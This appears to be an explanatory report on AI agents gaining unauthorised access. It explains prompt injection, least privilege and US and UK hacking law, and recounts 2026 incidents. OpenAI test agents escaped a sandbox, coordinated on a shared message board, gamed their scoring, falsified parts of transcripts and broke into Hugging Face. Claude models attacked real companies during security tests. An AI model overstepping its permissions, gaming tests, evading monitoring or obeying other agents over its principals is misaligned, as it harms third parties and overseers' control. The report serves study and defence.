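# Rogue AI agents and unauthorised access: incidents, threat models and the market for defences

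## What counts as a rogue agent and as unauthorised access

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company database. A chatbot only returns text for a person to act on, but an agent sends the email, edits the file or runs the query itself, so it needs access to real systems. During 2026, agents at AI laboratories and at ordinary companies accessed systems and data that their operators had not intended them to access. Journalists, security firms and investors began calling such agents "rogue", whether the agent went too far by itself or an outsider was steering it. Some people also use the word when the agent did exactly what its user asked.

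### How an agent works

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that equips the model with tools. The model itself only produces text. The scaffolding supplies it with instructions and a list of tools, and the model generates a request to use one. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, from which the model generates its next request. This loop continues until the model outputs a signal that it has finished or a limit stops it.

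The shopping assistant in the Comet browser, made by the AI company Perplexity, works this way. According to a court opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI litigation, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on how to navigate the site.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, says that people set an agent's goals, constraints and permissions, while the agent adapts its behaviour to the results it gets. Nobody specifies the steps in advance, which makes agents useful for loosely defined work but also lets errors compound, because each result feeds into the next step. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it.

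An agent's access depends on its credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The agent's instructions are a few sentences of English that a database never receives, so the database decides on access by checking the token.

In the hypothetical example used below, a company's finance department sets up an agent to match invoices to payments. The agent can read the mailbox where suppliers send their invoices, query the company's databases and write to suppliers about discrepancies. The administrator who created its token copied a senior accountant's permissions because that was quickest. As a result, the token gives the agent access to the payroll database, which it doesn't need, as well as the payments ledger it uses for matching.

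That token breaks the rule of least privilege, which is to give each user or program only the access its task needs. NIST lists the rule among the established security practices that organisations already apply to agents. In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from five countries gave similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate's announcement of the guidance called for strict privilege controls and for limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

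A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. AI laboratories use sandboxes to test what their models can do. The isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sandbox and break into the AI company Hugging Face.

In a prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system does. The six agencies describe a more harmful version, in which a phishing email causes an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware.

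This weakness looks much like SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by separating commands from data, so that the database can never run the data. David C argues that this fix is impossible for language models, because instructions and documents reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts the next token (here a fragment of a word, not a credential) from all of it. Training a model to prioritise its real instructions lowers the risk, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate it.

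### Two questions inside "unauthorised"

The word "unauthorised" conflates whether the system let the agent in with whether anyone with authority over the data permitted the access. A working credential lets an agent in, but it does not show that anyone with that authority gave permission.

Unauthorised access means reaching data or a system without permission from whoever may grant it, whether or not a technical barrier stood in the way. For example, an administrator might create an invoice agent's token by copying a role, without deciding anything about payroll, and the payroll database might then accept that token without raising an alarm. If the agent reads the payroll records, its access is unauthorised even though the token is valid, because the head of payroll, who decides who may see salaries, never agreed to it. Conversely, a security tester who breaks through a company's defences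 at the owner's request has permission despite defeating a barrier.

Under section 17 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990), access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and lacks consent from somebody who is. The definition does not mention passwords or barriers. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, uses the Allison case as an example. An employee with permission to open certain client accounts obtained data that she knew was off limits and passed it to people who forged credit cards. The House of Lords held that her access was unauthorised, although she had a working login.

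The Lords added that such an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of her authority. Companies that run agents often will not have defined those limits. The instruction "match invoices to payments", for example, only implies that payroll is out of bounds. The basic offence also requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised, and recklessness is not enough. So an agent that goes into payroll could well gain unauthorised access without anyone committing that offence.

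American law is closer to the technical question. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, covers people who "exceed authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took that to mean obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to the user, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. The defendant was a police sergeant who ran a licence plate search for money. He had access to the database, and his department's policy restricted only the purpose of a search, so he had not exceeded his access. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A token that opens payroll looks much like a raised gate, but *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) points out that the Court left open whether limits other than credentials can count as gates.

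Whether an agent's access is authorised also depends on whose permission counts. Amazon objected when Perplexity's assistant shopped on its site for Amazon customers who had agreed to it. In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon, reasoning that the customers' consent could not replace Amazon's. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the resulting ban, holding that the customer is the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals court ruling on agents and the hacking statute. The court left the ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

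The ruling is narrower than it sounds. It relied on the assistant working through the browser on the customer's own computer, and the judges left open what would follow if a provider had more control. Wu thinks this is a poor basis because agents increasingly run on their providers' servers, and would instead consider whose task the agent was carrying out. Under agency law, delegated authority covers only the purpose for which someone granted it.

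As a matter of common sense, that fits the invoice agent, because the company gave it a token for matching invoices, not for reading salaries. But Wu's legal rule is more lenient. It would treat an agent's entry as authorised to the same extent as its user's, unless the provider had used the session for its own purposes. An agent that only made a mistake would usually still count as authorised.

### Three routes to the payroll database

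Overreach occurs when an agent exceeds its intended scope with no attacker involved. Suppose an agent can't match a payment of £2,140 to any invoice. It searches every database its token gives it access to, finds an expense repayment of £2,140 in payroll, and reports a match. The match may be correct, but the agent has read several hundred salary records to find it.

In a hijack, an outsider steers someone else's agent, usually by prompt injection. For example, a fraudster posing as a supplier sends an invoice containing a hidden request for staff pay details to an agent whose job requires it to read invoices. The agent treats the request as an instruction, queries payroll and puts the answer in its reply to the fraudster.

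In misuse, an agent does harm that its own operator asked for, so no error or intruder is needed. For example, a clerk who runs the invoice agent but has no right to see salaries tells it to look up what colleagues earn, and it does. This access is as unauthorised as in the other two cases, but the agent is not rogue because it followed its operator's instructions.

In all three cases, the payroll database's access log would show a successful read by the invoice agent's account using a valid token. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes on the security of machine identities, describes a rogue agent as "legitimate identity, illegitimate behavior", and an access log records only the identity. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs to see what the agent was reading and writing before the query. David C recommends logging tool use and potentially the model's full input and output.

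| | Overreach | Hijack | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted payroll data | Nobody; the search for a match led there | The fraudster | The clerk |
| Is the agent rogue? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payroll access log | Agent's account, valid token, successful read | The same | The same |
| What the fuller log adds | No text asks for payroll data | The request sits inside an invoice | The request is in the clerk's instruction |

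Real cases will not always be this easy to classify. If the clerk had typed "find out where this money went, whatever it takes", it would be hard to say whether the search of payroll was overreach or part of the request. The classification depends on what the operator intended, and a one-line instruction is a poor record of that. The distinction still matters because each kind of case requires a different response. After a hijack, data has left the company and it has to find the outsider responsible, whereas after misuse it has to deal with an employee. A token limited to invoices and payments would have prevented access to payroll in all three cases.

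NIST makes similar distinctions. Its notice separates attacks on agents, such as indirect prompt injection, from harm done by "uncompromised models", and excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Others define "rogue" more broadly. The security firm Trend Micro divides rogue AI into accidental, subverted and malicious kinds. The malicious kind, which an attacker installs and which works as designed, is a case of misuse. Counting it as rogue hides the fact that better control of the model's behaviour protects the operator against the first two kinds but does not stop an operator who wants the harm.

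Shadow AI is a separate category, covering AI tools and agents that employees use without their employer's approval. The term describes a failure of the company's approval process, and an unapproved agent may still do its job perfectly. The invoice agent had all the approval it needed, so it was not shadow AI.

### The confused deputy

Part of this problem was known in computer security as the "confused deputy" long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

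Tymshare's customers used a compiler that had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the records, even though every component worked as built.

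Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and its own licence. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using for which file. Hardy favoured using a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. To send output to a file, a customer must then hand over a capability for it, and no customer held one for the billing file.

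The invoice agent is a deputy of this kind in two of the three cases. Neither the fraudster nor the clerk has a right to payroll data, but each gets it through the agent's token. In the overreach case, the agent has too much authority, but nobody else uses it.

In the Bignell case, which the Crown Prosecution Service sets beside Allison, the deputy was a person. Two police officers had a computer operator look up records for them, and he did not know that their purpose was private. The court found no unauthorised access by the officers. The Lords later suggested that this was because the officers had only made a request, and the operator had acted within his authority in answering it. The clerk probably could not rely on this reasoning, because typing an instruction to an agent looks much more like operating a computer than asking a colleague.

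David C argues that a language model can't be fixed in the way Hardy's compiler could. It is "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably tell its operator's words from a stranger's. David C therefore recommends limiting what a confused model can do, and passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

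Under this rule, the invoice agent loses access to payroll while it reads a supplier's invoice. It also loses access to the payments ledger, since suppliers aren't allowed to read that either. The company would have to split the job into two steps. The first would read the invoice, with no access to anything else, and extract a number and an amount. The second would take only those two fields to the ledger.

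### Why "rogue" does not mean malicious

A rogue agent, in the plain sense, is one that acts outside the scope its operator intended, either through its own overreach or because an outsider has hijacked it. This can be established by comparing what the agent did with what the operator wanted, without taking a view on whether a language model has intentions. Some security definitions also suggest bad intentions, as the word "rogue" does in ordinary speech. *Rogue agents*, a training course from the software security company Snyk, refers to "malicious or compromised" agents, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) applies the label to misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

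An AI agent can exceed its authority while pursuing only the goal its user gave it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the directorate calls this pattern specification gaming, in which an agent finds a loophole that meets the objective as stated but conflicts with what the person meant.

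An agent could still have aims of its own, but an investigator would need evidence of them beyond the unauthorised access itself. The invoice agent overreached because it was trying to account for £2,140, and the hijack served the purpose of the fraudster who wrote the invoice.

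## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into the servers behind Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The agents were taking a security test inside a sandbox, escaped, and searched for anything that might help them pass. No outsider was steering them, so this was overreach, though on a far larger scale than an invoice agent reading payroll records.

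Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

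### A test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 capture-the-flag exercises. In each one, the agent must use a known weakness in a practice program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how much damage a model could do, so it switches off the filters that normally stop the model from helping with an attack.

The agents in the break-in ran on two models. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with safeguards that were absent from the test.

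The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a package store, a server that keeps copies of software packages and downloads missing ones from the internet. The store ran on JFrog's Artifactory. Many agents in separate sandboxes used it with the same credential, so it connected sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

### Warnings from May to early July

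Agents first misused the store during training. On 8 May OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent a spreadsheet task it could not complete, because the task required files in Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to reach the internet through the store. It failed, but it left a file behind. On 12 May an agent that lacked a protein database file wrote a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. On 13 May other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the store became a message board. The shared credential let them write to the store, so they did not need to exploit a security flaw.

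Also on 13 May, an agent looking for the same missing file searched Hugging Face with a user's token that was exposed on the internet. This was already unauthorised access, because the token's owner had not given OpenAI permission to use it.

By 26 May agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

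It went on for another week. On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store, and responders who looked into the outage on 5 July found signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new work and told JFrog about the flaw. Rebuilding the store wiped the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

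OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or did not see what it meant. Yet their on-call colleagues had traced it eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. The leaders repaired a faulty server and restarted the same test, which still contained tasks that no model could solve. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

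### From a request for help to a break-in

The rebuilt store kept agents off the internet for about two days. Early on 8 July they reached it again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

Late that evening, an agent set up the message board that the attackers would use. According to a reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues, the agent had concluded that its task was impossible because the practice program threw away the output of the bug it was supposed to use. It had noticed other agents using the store, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

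The next morning a second agent joined with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second began assigning work. It eventually sent hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of them on to others. The agents set up personal mailboxes and a system of holds and vetoes for shared equipment. The system did not always work. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when none did.

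Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own task, because the results might help others cheat. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured those that hesitated.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal internal information. Other agents did the same, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI calculates that the agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) less than 13 hours later.

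At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Two companies investigate the same incident

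Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI tools that look for connections between signals in its security logs. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack log with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, and ran it on its own machines. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and said publicly that it did not know which model had powered the agents.

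On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer. It wanted to know whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later an alert went off inside OpenAI. Agents running on yet another internal model had found keys that the earlier agents had left in the store, and had used them to regain administrator access. They then took control of a research cluster. Responders began shutting down the tests, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its own systems, and had found the address of OpenAI's package store while investigating. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

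### What the agents reached

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the message board. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 that did, and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged among them. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90% joined it.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its staff messaging platform. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions, which fits the "more than 17,000" events in Hugging Face's log. Hugging Face also mentions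 tens of thousands of automated actions, so the agents may have done more than the log recorded.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. A doctored model would have spread beyond the company to everyone who downloaded it. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

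Agents took private data from Hugging Face, which was still checking for harm to customers when it published its statement in July. OpenAI later reported that agents had downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account and copied rows from private datasets, some of them into a public dataset where others could have seen them. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but the change never went into use. Agents also took over an application that a customer of another company, Modal, was running on Modal's cloud service, though Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

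### Why the agents went so far

Unsolvable tasks gave the agents a reason to look for answers elsewhere. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the practice programs cannot yield the flag through the intended weakness. If both figures are right, models must have been getting some correct answers by unintended routes well before July.

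Agents on this test could have reported that their task was impossible and stopped, but they rarely did. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to end up on the message board.

OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp. The page had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the machine to change the time, and was rewarded again. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is closely related to the specification gaming of the gym-booking assistant. OpenAI's review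 found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as training went on. Wijk and colleagues did not examine training, so this part of the explanation depends on OpenAI's review of its own work.

The spread was easier because a shared credential gave agents a common place to write, and because Hugging Face's users had left tokens where anyone could find them. But stricter credentials alone would not have been enough. OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, and agents had a new message board within days.

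The agents also took instructions from each other. OpenAI describes one agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting in its written reasoning that the task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. This works much like prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent rather than an outsider. An outsider who managed to write to the board could presumably have given orders too.

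Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. They quote one agent's reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few agents refused to join. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), while the intrusion continued. In about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

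OpenAI's usual safeguards, which work from outside the models, could have stopped this but were not running. After the incident, the company repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use. OpenAI reports that with these in place, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about the products it sells, but it also suggests that the original test lacked a simple precaution, such as an instruction to stay inside the sandbox. Such an instruction need not defeat the purpose of a hacking test, as filters that block hacking would.

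OpenAI also did not monitor the ExploitGym tests with the software it already used to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An alert also does not guarantee that staff will stop a run. Staff investigated one on 27 June and let the run continue.

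The new rules address that failure. When the monitor calls staff about a severe alert, they must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It is also training models to stop and say so when a task is broken. OpenAI still regards ordinary security measures such as least privilege as vital, but warns against trusting any single one.

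### Were the agents after the answers?

OpenAI's technical report presents the break-in as an attempt to solve the test by finding the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

By then the agents hardly needed the answers, because within hours of the first message they had worked out from public information how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which says that an agent must use the intended weakness to get the flag. The agents inferred that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a calculated flag. They hoped to find details of this scorer in Hugging Face's private data so that they could get past it.

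OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting a calculated flag. They spent much of the attack trying to defeat a safeguard that did not exist.

To measure motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the classifier had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the attackers and solutions or earlier attempts for 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they note that the two motives are often hard to tell apart, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both an answer and how it was graded.

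The two accounts are closer than they seem. OpenAI says in its summary that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of their assumptions about the grading. But the difference affects what would prevent a repeat. Hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has them. Telling agents that a calculated flag would pass might have prevented the attacks but would have made the test worthless. Giving agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible would address both motives.

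### An outside investigation on agreed terms

The outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice when the data turned out to be incomplete. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

There was too much material for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues report that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. Their figures for agents and messages are more reliable than their findings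 on motive, because they could trace a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The findings on motive depend much more on the AI's reading. The two reports also differ on how far the records can be trusted. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

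A more serious objection to the terms is that the company under investigation helped decide what the investigators could ask. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs that staff saw in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its response, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed some details of how it had trained the research model.

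Wijk and colleagues published these terms themselves. They say they took no payment for the assessment and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also praise the company's cooperation and call the exercise an excellent precedent. These statements make hidden influence on their findings less likely, but they do not fill the gaps. The biggest is whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests sooner. On that question, the public has OpenAI's own account and the accusations of people suing it.

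### Who answers for the break-in

Pressure on OpenAI for a fuller explanation began within days. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In August the attorneys general of a coalition of 15 states added to the pressure, telling OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law. City & State PA (2026) quotes a passage that mentions consumer protection and data privacy.

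LASST, a public interest law group, filed the first of two lawsuits in California's state courts on 29 September. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' actions and knew they were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI called the suit meritless, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

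California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair and unlawful business practices and calling it a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then withheld details from the state's investigators (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

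The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, repayment of money that people lost, and any profits from the risky practices. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They would be far larger if the judge counted every user who relied on the company's safety claims, but even then the court order may matter more.

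OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. This has some merit, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings. In a statement quoted by Smalley, the company also pointed to its openness after the incident, including an independent report that it said it had "commissioned and published". However, Wijk and colleagues describe their report as an unpaid assessment that they published themselves.

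Neither California's claims nor the passage from the attorneys general's letter contains an accusation of hacking against OpenAI. If a person had done what these agents did, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be the obvious law to apply. The lack of permission would be easy to show, because nobody entitled to let OpenAI into Hugging Face's production servers had done so. Hugging Face's customers had not invited the agents either, whereas Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was over an assistant that Amazon's customers had invited.

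The difficulty is that the Act punishes only people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Recklessness about the damage can make the offence more serious, but the entry must still be intentional. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they have to prove the same kind of violation. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert but not a lawyer, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is knowingly hacking a website, and that OpenAI might not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

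A prosecutor could try to prove intent from the agents' written reasoning, in which they noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds and continued anyway. The same reasoning from a human tester would be damning. But a company commits a crime through the people who act for it, and a court would have to extend that principle to software before it could treat a language model's reasoning as the company's state of mind.

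A prosecutor could instead rely on what OpenAI's staff knew. American courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it. Some staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, and others had traced the message board in June. But a prosecutor would have to show that they thought a break-in at another company was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. The public evidence looks more like poor communication and bad judgement, so a conviction seems unlikely. A laboratory that ran the same kind of test again without fixing the causes would find it harder to plead ignorance. California's claims avoid this problem because they concern decisions that people at OpenAI made about testing and about what to tell the public.

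## Claude, Meta and Google models enter real companies during security tests

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own security tests for similar cases. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. It published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

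A fourth incident became public in August. Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models also broke into real companies during tests. The tests at all three AI companies involved the same outside firm, Irregular, which builds and runs practice environments for AI developers.

### Tests that should have been offline

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises with fictional targets. In each, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the practice machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. Claude used this open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox.

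The false statement gave Claude a reason to treat anything it found as part of the exercise. Designers of such exercises add realistic details, so a convincing company website doesn't prove that the company exists. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. As in OpenAI's test, the filters against hacking were off, but the models still had their normal safety training.

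Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents for the search because there was a lot of material and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, whose staff had also worked on the outside investigation of OpenAI. The transcripts included the fourth incident.

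It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

### What each model did

The four incidents, all cases of overreach, took place over seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

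An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the oldest incident, in January 2026. It accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised the problem and tried to end the run, but the command for giving up did not work because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to end the run seven more times. It also kept looking for the flag, and found a route to the internet and a machine belonging to an outside organisation. A password stored there gave it administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. In its written reasoning, it nearly always treated these machines as part of the exercise, and it never considered whether it had permission to enter them. The run ended only when the model had used up its budget.

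Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application, but a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one. In four separate runs, the model failed to get the flag from the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records, deleted an account and retrieved users' chat histories. It wrote in its reasoning that the website was real, but it assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. The fact that the target was real did not stop any of the four runs. In the closely studied run, the attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

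Exercise organisers cannot give permission on behalf of a company they have never contacted, so this access was unauthorised whatever the model assumed. In July, Anthropic considered it the most harmful of the three incidents it then knew about.

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine and reached the internet. It ran a series of checks to see whether this was the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, tried to get into several and succeeded with one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. It was the only model in the four incidents to stop for that reason.

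Claude Mythos 5 made the most elaborate attempt. Documents in its exercise told the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public store from which people install most Python software, and wait for its target to install it. It needed an email address to open an account and spent most of the run trying to get one, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

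Mythos 5 eventually published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out.

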